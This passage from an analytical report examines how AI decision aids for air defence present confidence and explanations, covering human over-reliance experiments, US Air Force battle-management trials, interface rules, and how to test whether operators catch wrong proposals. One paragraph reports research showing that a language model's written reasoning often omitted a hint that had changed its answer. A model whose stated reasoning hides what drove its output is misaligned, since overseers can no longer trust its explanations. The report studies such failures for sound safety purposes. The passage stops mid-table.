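In most of these experiments, the researchers built the aid and knew how accurate it was, but a real system's stated confidence may be wrong. Software is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 80 per cent of the tracks it calls 80 per cent likely to be hostile should be hostile. Calibration alone does not make an aid useful. On the quiet day, software that called every track 1 per cent likely to be hostile would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help operators tell hostile tracks from the others.

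A classifier can lose its calibration when it is used in a place with a different mix of aircraft. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks and is well calibrated on that mixture. An output of 95 per cent then means the odds are 19 to 1 that the track is hostile. Where only one track in 100 is hostile, multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of 16 per cent. Engineers can correct for this, but they again need an estimate of the base rate.

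An unfamiliar object is harder to correct for. Gardony and colleagues point out that current target classifiers perform poorly in "open-set" conditions, where some objects are of kinds that the training data did not cover. A classifier limited to airliner, fighter and missile divides all its probability among those three, even when the object is a new type of drone. It may give one of them a high probability because the drone resembles the other two even less.

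Large language models, which might summarise a track or recommend a label, have shown the same weakness. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues asked leading models to answer very hard academic questions and state their confidence. The models got most answers wrong, often with high confidence. The test exaggerates the problem because its makers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and newer models score far better. The result is still relevant to air defence because crews depend on the aid most in unusual cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that models make such errors because common training and testing methods reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

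In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. The wording of an AI summary on a console could therefore affect an officer's confidence as much as a printed percentage does. Rewording the explanations only works if the model's internal confidence is reasonably accurate.

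Checking calibration takes more cases than a war usually provides. If a perfectly calibrated system gave 90 per cent confidence to each of 20 identifications, it would still get 16 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time, so a score of 16 would be only weak evidence of overconfidence. There were only 11 Patriot engagements in 2003. Developers therefore have to rely on simulations and exercises, which may contain a different mix of aircraft and fewer broken transponders than a war. A confidence figure should come with a note of the conditions in which developers checked it, and the display should withhold the figure when current conditions are clearly different.

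A single percentage also cannot show whether evidence is conflicting or missing. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that an automated identity estimate should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the user. Such a model can give weight to "friend or hostile" without dividing it between the two. If strong cues point in opposite directions, it might give 0.5 to "friend" and 0.5 to "hostile". If the sensors have supplied nothing useful, it can give the full weight of 1 to "friend or hostile". An ordinary probability display could show 50 per cent in both cases, although the officer should examine the conflicting cues in the first and needs to find out whether the sensors are working in the second.

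## Experiments on explaining recommendations and on over-reliance

A confidence figure can show an officer that a label may be wrong, but it doesn't help the officer find the mistake. An explanation might, because the officer may know something the software doesn't about one of the cues behind the label. But an explanation takes time to read, and a plausible explanation of a wrong proposal can make an officer more willing to fire.

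### What an explanation of a proposal could contain

Suppose an aircraft is 40 km from a defended airfield and flying towards it at 250 m/s. The battery must engage the aircraft by the time it is 15 km away, so when the system proposes to fire, the officer has 100 seconds to answer. The console could explain the proposal with any of the information below, all of it invented for this example.

| Content | Example | Mistake it could expose |
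|---|---|---|
| Cues used | No IFF reply; outside its air corridor; descending | The battery's IFF equipment has a fault |
| Rule applied | "Hostile" if two of these three cues are present | The rule is too broad for the local threat |
| Cues that disagree | Slowing down; no attack radar detected | The software gave too little weight to signs of a landing |
| Alternatives rejected | Query the aircraft again | The software never considered calling the pilot by radio |
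| Predicted result of firing | 90 per cent chance of destroying the aircraft | An airliner is close to the missile's path |
| Predicted result of waiting 30 seconds | The same chance, with 70 seconds left to decide | There is no need to fire yet |

The Navy's TADMUS prototype covered the first and third rows with its list of evidence for and against a threat. The last row may be just as valuable, because a system that offers only "accept" and "reject" doesn't show operators that they can wait. In this example, the crew can wait half a minute without losing anything and use that time to query the aircraft again.

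In a rule-based system, the console can show the rule that produced a label. A neural network contains no such rule, so a separate calculation usually has to estimate which inputs mattered, and that estimate can be wrong even when the label is right. Language models can write explanations, but these may leave out what mattered. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, examined cases where a hint inserted into a question had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the company's models, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but developers still need to test the explanations separately from the labels.

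### Three levels of transparency

Many experiments on explanations use a model that US Army researchers described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It adapts Endsley's three parts of situation awareness to describe what a display should show about an agent, meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence.

- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes, such as "fire at track 27 from launcher A".
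- **Level 2** adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. For track 27, this would include the cues behind the "hostile" label.
- **Level 3** adds what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

The levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. That may suit an operator choosing a route for a robot, but it would be dangerous in air defence, because the reasons for thinking that a track is hostile are all on level 2. An operator who saw only "Fire at track 27, 90 per cent chance of a kill" could not tell from that message whether the track was a bomber or an airliner.

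In this model, transparency is meant to help people trust software as much as it deserves, so a display that reveals an unreliable system should lower their trust. Chen and colleagues list five possible results: the operator can accept correct advice, override correct advice, accept wrong advice, override wrong advice and do the right thing, or override wrong advice and make a different mistake. In the fifth case, for example, an officer might correctly refuse to fire at one friendly aircraft and then fire at another. An experiment that offers only two plans, one of them right, cannot detect this kind of error.

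### Students who could see the reasons

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice. College students directed a group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the recommended plan was wrong because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

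At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. The middle level added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The highest level also stated what the agent was unsure about, for instance how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses percentages from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation. The table's first row is calculated from the increases given in the review.

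| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice (%) | Rejected wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76 | 55 |
| Plan and reasons | 87 | 67 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89 | 81 |

Participants got better at telling good advice from bad. If they had only become more suspicious, they would also have rejected more of the correct advice. These averages correspond to a $d'$ (the sensitivity score from the dot experiments) of about 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload.

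Two features of the experiment probably helped. The agent was wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it, whereas a Patriot crew may never have seen a wrong label outside an exercise. Participants also had the information the agent had overlooked, so they could compare it with the agent's reasons. An officer on USS Gettysburg who knew when that night's strike aircraft were due back could have checked a proposal to shoot at them in the same way, but the crew that shot down the British Tornado had no outside information to compare with the software's reasons.

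The uncertainty messages in this experiment were also more specific than a percentage. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" gives the operator a particular factor to consider. An equivalent message in air defence would be "IFF may be unreliable at this range", which an officer could act on by calling the aircraft.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews this experiment and a later version by Stowers and colleagues, which displayed predicted outcomes and uncertainty separately. According to the review, participants again did best when they saw all the information, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. Mercado's finding that the extra information did not slow participants may therefore depend on the screen layout.

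### When one more detail undid the benefit

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments in which people guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. Some participants received only the recommendation. Others also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a further group learned how old the fog report was.

In the first experiment, participants who were given the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but adding the age of the report brought errors back to about the level seen with no reason. An officer would want to know that a report is an hour old. The problem seems to be that participants who saw "1 hour" had to work out whether the report still mattered while also watching for threats and answering radio messages. A console that shows the age of an IFF reply should therefore also indicate when the reply is too old to rely on.

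Participants in the two groups that performed worse also reported more trust in the agent. A developer who chose the version that users said they trusted most would have picked one of the worse ones.

In the second experiment, participants could see information about both the original route and the proposed one. Giving them the agent's reasons as well helped little, and people who rated themselves as prone to complacency did worse with the reasons than without them. When operators can see the relevant facts directly, an explanation may only give them more to read.

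### Showing what will happen next

Showing predicted outcomes improved awareness in one experiment from the same research programme. Selkowitz and colleagues had people monitor a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. When the display included the robot's predicted use of resources, participants understood its reasoning better and predicted its actions more accurately. Adding information about the robot's uncertainty did not improve awareness further. Participants did not have to approve or stop anything, so the experiment did not test whether better awareness leads to better decisions.

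Predictions may have made decisions worse in a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues. Bhaskara reports that people who saw how each choice would affect the mission's total resources used more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning. The predicted schedule caused a similar problem in Mitchell and colleagues' four-drone experiment.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) proposed an aid that would predict the consequences of different courses of action. They modelled the steps from detection to engagement and used simulations to show how automation could speed them up. Human decisions were enough in their low-stress scenario, while the high-stress one relied on full automation. They left human decision times for future research, so the project supports using automation to save time but does not show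 that operators would decide better if they saw the predictions.

When the software proposes firing, I expect the prediction of what will happen if the operator waits to be safer than a long list of possible futures, but none of these experiments tests that directly. The prediction also has to account for both explanations of the track. Software that has already labelled an aircraft hostile may calculate that waiting risks an attack on the airfield and leave out the chance that the aircraft will identify itself.

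### The time it costs to check

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied similar advice about uncrewed vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that people used advice more accurately when the display showed more of the reasoning behind it. Telling them the automation's confidence level brought no overall benefit. The paper also warns that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice, whether or not it is right.

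Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that checking advice less can be a deliberate strategy. People may have a good reason for it, since an officer who tries to examine every proposal thoroughly during a mass attack will not get to some of them.

An explanation helps a busy officer only if it lets them catch more errors per second of checking. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read. Suppose, with invented times, that an officer has 160 seconds for 20 proposals and approves any left unchecked. Without explanations, each check takes ten seconds and catches 55 per cent of wrong proposals, as in Mercado's plan-only condition. The officer checks 16 proposals and catches 44 per cent of all the wrong ones. With explanations, each check catches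 81 per cent but takes 16 seconds, so the officer checks only ten proposals and catches about 40 per cent. With these figures, explanations help only if they lengthen each check by less than about 47 per cent. If the officer has time to check every proposal, the extra seconds do no harm.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Air defence operators may have less than 12 seconds, since a missile attack can leave only a few seconds per track. Nobody can read a paragraph in that time, so an explanation can be at most a few words or a symbol beside the track.

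Letting operators choose how much an aid shows them does not seem to help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose the level of transparency were no more accurate than those given a fixed level. A designer can therefore set the level in advance and spare the crew another decision.

### Pilots and navigators

Professionals may use explanations differently from students who are new to a task. In 2014, Helldin and colleagues tested fighter pilots with an aid for classifying targets. The pilots saw written information about an object, the same information with a suggested class, or both with a graph of the sensor values and their uncertainty. They classified the most targets correctly with the fullest display, and trusted it most. According to the 2018 review, they also took longer and reported a higher workload with it.

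The pilots were slower even when the aid added only a suggestion, presumably because they compared it with the data. Such a delay could be a sign of real judgement. Whether there is time for it depends on the target, and the pilots expected to become faster with training.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on ships that avoid collisions automatically, tested 34 navigators. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The dissertation includes a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024). In those experiments, transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload, but the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

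Better average performance is limited evidence that an aid will help operators catch the errors of a console that is nearly always right. The aid could raise the average by persuading people to accept more correct proposals, and still leave them just as likely to approve the rare shot at a friendly aircraft. Of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, only Mercado's reported a separate rate for rejecting wrong advice.

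### How readily people accept wrong advice

Early experiments on automation bias used simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges with or without a highly reliable aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid although the gauges, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

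Professional pilots also over-relied on automation. In a simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998), every airline pilot who received a false engine fire message shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. The crew of USS Vincennes similarly remembered a descent that was not in the recordings, although their false idea did not come from the computer.

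Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, argued that errors from over-reliance on automation are especially likely in military command, because a ready-made solution discourages people from looking for contrary information and time pressure makes the search harder. She advised against high levels of automation for decisions with many changing constraints. Her paper draws mainly on earlier experiments, several of them in aviation, so it is better evidence of a general tendency than of how often air-defence crews make these errors.

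In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a task closer to air defence. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most knowledge.

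If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to accept wrong advice than no course at all. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned. It also measured general knowledge of AI, not knowledge of when a particular radar system mislabels aircraft, and soldiers in the Patriot interviews considered the latter the most important.

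### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Other experiments contradict Mercado's result. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in an experiment with 308 participants. People relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself.

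Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their experiments, most of which used mazes, involved 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem unaided. Mercado's participants could compare a short list of reasons with a message they had just read. A fluent argument about a law question is much harder to check, because the reader almost has to answer the question first.

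For a console, this favours reasons the crew can verify. They can easily compare "No IFF reply since 22:10" with a known equipment fault. "The flight profile is consistent with hostile intent" gives them nothing to check, although it sounds more like an explanation. Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, also found that explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect than those prescribing what to do.

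Even an easily checked reason can mislead if the check uses the same faulty data, as it would have for the operator who shot down Flight 752. An explanation should therefore name the sensor that produced each cue and mark any cue that a second source has confirmed.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people who judged how to make meals healthier. The other designs made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants liked them less, and people who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most.

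Making operators commit to a judgement before they see the aid's recommendation only partly protects against over-reliance. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants identified targets in a simulated drone mission, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell substantially. The symbol that had identified each target was no longer on the screen, so they could not check who was right. An air-defence console should keep the cues visible when it shows its label, so that an officer who disagrees can look again.

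The approach could also reinforce an officer's own mistake. In the Fort Bliss experiments, officers reinterpreted later evidence to fit their first impression, and a formal first answer might make that impression harder to give up. The approach also takes time that the crew may not have, especially in veto mode.

A two-person crew might get some of the benefit without delaying every shot. The assistant could judge the cues without seeing the label while the control officer worked with the full display, and the console would alert both if they disagreed. This would make the assistant a more independent check, but the arrangement would need to be tested at a real console because the assistant has other work to do.

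### Showing only the evidence against

A computer can also warn operators only when it finds a problem with their decision. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) tested such a system in *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*. Laboratory staff identified antibodies in blood samples themselves, and the computer warned them when it detected a mistake. Staff who used the system made far fewer wrong identifications than those who worked without it. An air-defence version might interrupt an officer who is about to approve a shot and display the message "civil reply received 40 seconds ago".

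Such a system takes very little reading time when nothing is wrong. But operators may come to treat the absence of a warning as approval, which is also automation bias. If the critic uses the same software that produced the original label, it will tend to give no warning when that label is wrong but was assigned with high confidence.

Showing only the evidence against firing would also make crews slower to shoot at real attackers, like the jet that attacked USS Stark. The alternative is to challenge whichever decision the officer is about to make, including a decision to hold fire. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on people checking facts with a language model. People relied too much on the model's explanation when it was wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced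 this over-reliance, but they still did no better than people who used a search engine to find the evidence themselves.

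## Field trials of AI decision aids, and the requirements they are tested against

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI decision aids with serving operators in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). For two weeks at a time, software teams build tools for one part of an air battle manager's job, and battle managers use them in simulated missions in Las Vegas. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre. They usually have minutes to decide, whereas a Patriot crew may have seconds. The tools mainly choose weapons and plan missions, so the results apply more readily to weapon assignment than to identification.

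### Faster options, some of them wrong

DASH 1, in April 2025, concerned which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable, according to the military communications association AFCEA. MilitarySpot reports that battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. But the battle managers had already practised on the first scenario when they got the software, so practice may explain part of the gain. Letting half of them use the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

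In DASH 2, that July, the tools ranked the available weapons for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software matched people's accuracy, made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the software had produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's options would not have worked.

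The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. An operator who checked only that the weapon suited the target would have approved it.

The speed figures are also inconsistent. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to eight seconds makes the process 120 times as fast, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a factor of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). One airman told the same reporter that the unaided process took about ten minutes. The officials may have timed different steps.

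Equal accuracy is also less reassuring when the software produces so many more solutions. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Ohlund said that about 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 300 options would include 90 invalid ones, and checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take a person 50 minutes. Battle managers saw a ranked list and would mostly look at the top of it, so the error rate among the first few options, which the Air Force has not published, matters far more than the overall rate.

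DefenseScoop also reports that the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident in their decisions. In laboratory studies, reasons sometimes raised people's confidence in wrong advice.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven software teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable.

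The Air Force decided which options were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The published accounts don't report who the judges were, what criteria they used, whether they knew which options came from software, or how many options they scored. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. The public record is essentially a press release and an interview with Ohlund. The press release is also slightly inconsistent, because it describes the software as "up to 90% faster", while going from 19 minutes to under one is a reduction of about 95 per cent.

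The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable options 90 per cent of the time, and judges score 30 options from each. The highest-scoring tool would score about 97 per cent on average, through luck alone. Luck of this kind can't explain a gap as large as the one between 97 and 48 per cent, but it is a reason not to expect the same tool to score 97 per cent next time.

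Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave the participants an hour under pressure to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software, which nobody can do for data arriving at an air-defence console during an attack.

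DASH 3 also does not show that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described. The organisers did not fully include weather because of limits in the simulation. They introduced some of its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool that still ignored cloud when choosing an infrared-guided weapon might therefore not have been marked down. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan can overlook the weather without containing any.

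The bigger limitation for air defence is that the 97 and 48 per cent figures measure how well software and people produce options, while an operator reviewing an engagement proposal has to recognise a bad one. If the best tool produces 100 options, about three are not viable, and it scores 97 per cent whether the operator catches all three or approves them. People who produced viable plans only about half the time may also be poor judges of the software's plans, although it is often easier to spot a flaw in a plan than to write a good one in an hour. DASH 3 could have tested this by asking the same operators to identify the software's bad options, but no such result is public.

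Some participants did edit the outputs they received. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told DVIDS that some were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start, and that working with them had increased her trust. A planner with several minutes can repair such a solution, but a Patriot officer who receives a proposal to fire at a wrongly labelled aircraft has to refuse it.

### Three tools in a chain

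In May 2026 the Air Force combined several of these tools in a two-week experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One function recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of carrying them out, and a third added the supporting forces to make a complete plan. Henley's official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the software.

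The captain was comparing his team's performance with its performance a week earlier. During that week the team had practised, and the developers sitting behind it had changed the software in response to its comments. The official account gives no error rates. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) that analysis was continuing, and the early trends he described concerned only speed and the number of viable options.

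When tools are joined, their errors can accumulate and become harder to trace. If three functions are each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way, the final plan is right about 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 73 per cent. An operator who sees only the finished plan also cannot tell which function made the mistake. In MASH, the software showed the same interface whichever company's tool was running behind it. This saves operators from learning several screens, but they might not notice if a less reliable tool replaced a better one. The screen should show which tool produced each part of a proposal.

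The Air Force used the operators in MASH as "expert evaluators" and ordered them to look for weaknesses in the software. This is a good way to improve a prototype but a poor way to measure over-reliance, because people told to find faults will look harder than a crew ten hours into an uneventful watch. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a further DASH in the summer of 2026 gave crews and companies live measurements of how each trial was going, but it gives no figures for errors or viability.

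### Prototypes closer to the decision to fire

A Canadian-led team built the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, an aid that deals more directly with permission to fire. It guides the operator through the steps required before an attack, including positive identification and an estimate of harm to civilians. It checks a proposed strike against the laws of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and standard procedures, and blocks the weapon until every step is complete. Four allied nations tried it in a large exercise where one operator controlled uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land, at sea and under water. Participants rated it among the three greatest strengths of the command system and said it took a lot of stress off the operator.

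Unlike a warning, a block still works when a tired operator ignores the screen. But the software can check only that someone has completed the identification step, not whether the identification is correct. If the operator copies the system's own label, a wrong label passes the check. The delay may also be unacceptable against a missile 30 seconds away, so an air-defence version would need a faster procedure for some targets, and the software would have to decide which targets qualify. The organisers of the exercise measured participants' opinions of the aid. To show that it prevents wrong attacks, they would have had to include targets that looked legitimate but were not.

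The Royal Navy tested two aids at sea in 2021, during the missile-defence exercise Formidable Shield off Scotland. STARTLE monitors the air picture and alerts the crew to possible threats. SYCOIEA evaluates threats and recommends weapons against them. The Navy reported that the aids helped sailors identify incoming missiles more quickly. Such trials use real radars and real target missiles, which no simulator fully reproduces. However, the crew knew missiles were coming, and safety rules keep airliners and unplanned friendly aircraft out of a firing range. The exercise was therefore a fair test of how quickly the aids detected threats, but it provided little evidence about whether they would lead a crew to fire at something harmless. The Navy does not seem to have published counts of misses or false alarms.

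INCOMMANDS (Innovative Naval Combat Management Decision Support), an earlier Canadian naval prototype, was meant to help frigate crews evaluate threats and assign weapons. It was a simulator project, so its results fit better with those of TADMUS than with those of trials at sea.

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) has gone much further. It connects different radars and launchers, and the Army is replacing Patriot's own control stations with it. Soldiers first tested it as a complete system in 2016, and evaluators found the software immature. The Army reworked it before the main operational test in 2022. Sharing data from several radars could give an operator the independent check that was missing in some of the friendly-fire cases. The public test summaries seem to contain little about whether operators use the console to question a label.

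### What the rules require of the interface

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, so it applies to both veto and consent modes. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

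The requirement for status feedback could be very useful if officials apply it strictly, because it would then cover warnings that IFF is unreliable or that returning a launcher to ready will release a missile. But a developer could also satisfy it with a row of green lights. None of the three interface requirements obliges a developer to show the evidence for a label or the chance that the label is wrong. The directive also exempts some systems from the special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, namely operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or mass attacks.

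Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, summarises operators' own duties under the directive as using the weapon with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Operators can take more care when the console shows the cues behind a label.

The directive may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have appeared by early October, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

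MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for human engineering, sets detailed design criteria for displays, controls, warning signals and workspaces. An inspector can use it to check, for example, whether text is large enough to read from the operator's seat. But most of the criteria concern how a console presents information, so designers still have to work out which information a particular decision needs, such as the altitude trend that the Vincennes crew lacked.

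### The fields of a recommendation

The most specific published rules for the content of a recommendation come from a software standard, the Object Management Group's *Tactical Decision Aids Interface (TDAI)* (2023). It defines how one company's decision aid sends recommendations to another company's command system. Each recommendation includes data about itself. The group is an industry consortium, and BAE Systems submitted the specification.

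| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis probability | The chance that the recommendation is correct, if the model behind it applies |
| Model probability | The chance that the model applies to these inputs |
| Outcome probability | The chance that following the recommendation will succeed |
| Behaviour | Whether the recipient must obey, should act after confirmation, or should weigh other advice too |
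| Algorithm | The type of algorithm and how its developers validated it |
| Endorsement | The kind of user who has endorsed the recommendation, and how |
| Priority | How urgently the recipient should treat it |

Separating the first two probabilities is a good idea, and most confidence displays don't do it. The British Tornado, for example, may have perfectly matched the software's over-broad missile rule, in which case confidence within the model would have been high even though the model did not apply.

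If $h$ is the hypothesis probability and $m$ the model probability, the chance that the recommendation is correct lies between

$$hm \quad\text{and}\quad hm + (1-m)$$

because nothing is known about the cases where the model does not apply. With $h$ at 95 per cent and $m$ at 60, the chance could be anywhere from 57 to 97 per cent. A console that displayed only the 95 would badly mislead its operator.

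However, all three probabilities are apparently optional, because the specification marks them like other values that a system may leave blank, such as the roughest sea in which a ship can operate. The standard fields also don't include the cues for and against a recommendation, though developers could add a field for them through the specification's extensions. The specification governs messages between programs, so a command system could receive every field and show the operator none of them.

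The specification is more immediately useful for testing. The command system responds to each recommendation with "accepted", "deferred" or "rejected", and can attach a reason. "Deferred" can mean that the recommendation is waiting for an operator's approval, and a second response then follows. A log of these responses, with times added, would show how often operators reject recommendations and roughly how long they take to decide. The software may also reject a recommendation, giving an error code as the reason, so the log would have to record who or what made each decision. The log still would not show whether a rejection was right, because in ordinary use nobody knows which recommendations were wrong.

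### How to test whether operators judge

Experimenters can solve this problem by planting wrong proposals in a simulator, where they know the truth. They can use the accidents and trials to choose which mistakes to plant.

| Planted problem | Information that could expose it |
|---|---|
| A friendly aircraft labelled as a missile | Planned return routes, or a report from another unit |
| A friendly aircraft that is unknown because IFF has failed | The state of the ship's or battery's IFF equipment |
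| A false track caused by interference | A second radar that detects nothing there |
| An airliner displayed on the wrong bearing | Civil departure routes drawn over the radar picture |
| A suitable target with an unsuitable weapon | Weather and the weapon's limits |
| A real attacker that the software does not flag | The raw track, or a report from another sensor |

The test also needs to include correct proposals to fire at real attackers, including some attackers that look harmless. Otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The crew should be able to use the equipment in front of it to detect every problem, except in a few trials where the right response is to notice that information is missing and ask for it.

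Anyone designing a trial has to decide how often the aid's proposals should be wrong. In many of the laboratory experiments, between a fifth and two fifths of the advice was wrong. A 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people searching images for tools missed about 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A test with frequent errors will therefore probably make operators look more vigilant than they would be in service.

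Testing at realistic error rates requires a lot of data, though. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, 20 crews who judge 150 proposals each will see only 30 wrong ones in total. If they reject 15, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 31 to 69 per cent. That is precise enough to detect that crews approve nearly everything, but not to choose between two similar displays. A sensible programme would compare displays in shorter sessions with frequent errors, then test the best one in long watches with rare errors. Some of those errors should come near the end of a watch, and nobody should tell the crews how many to expect.

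The experimenters should report how often operators reject wrong proposals separately from how often they reject correct ones. A hypothetical comparison of two displays, with 1,000 proposals of which ten are wrong, shows why.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted, out of 990 | 980 | 960 |
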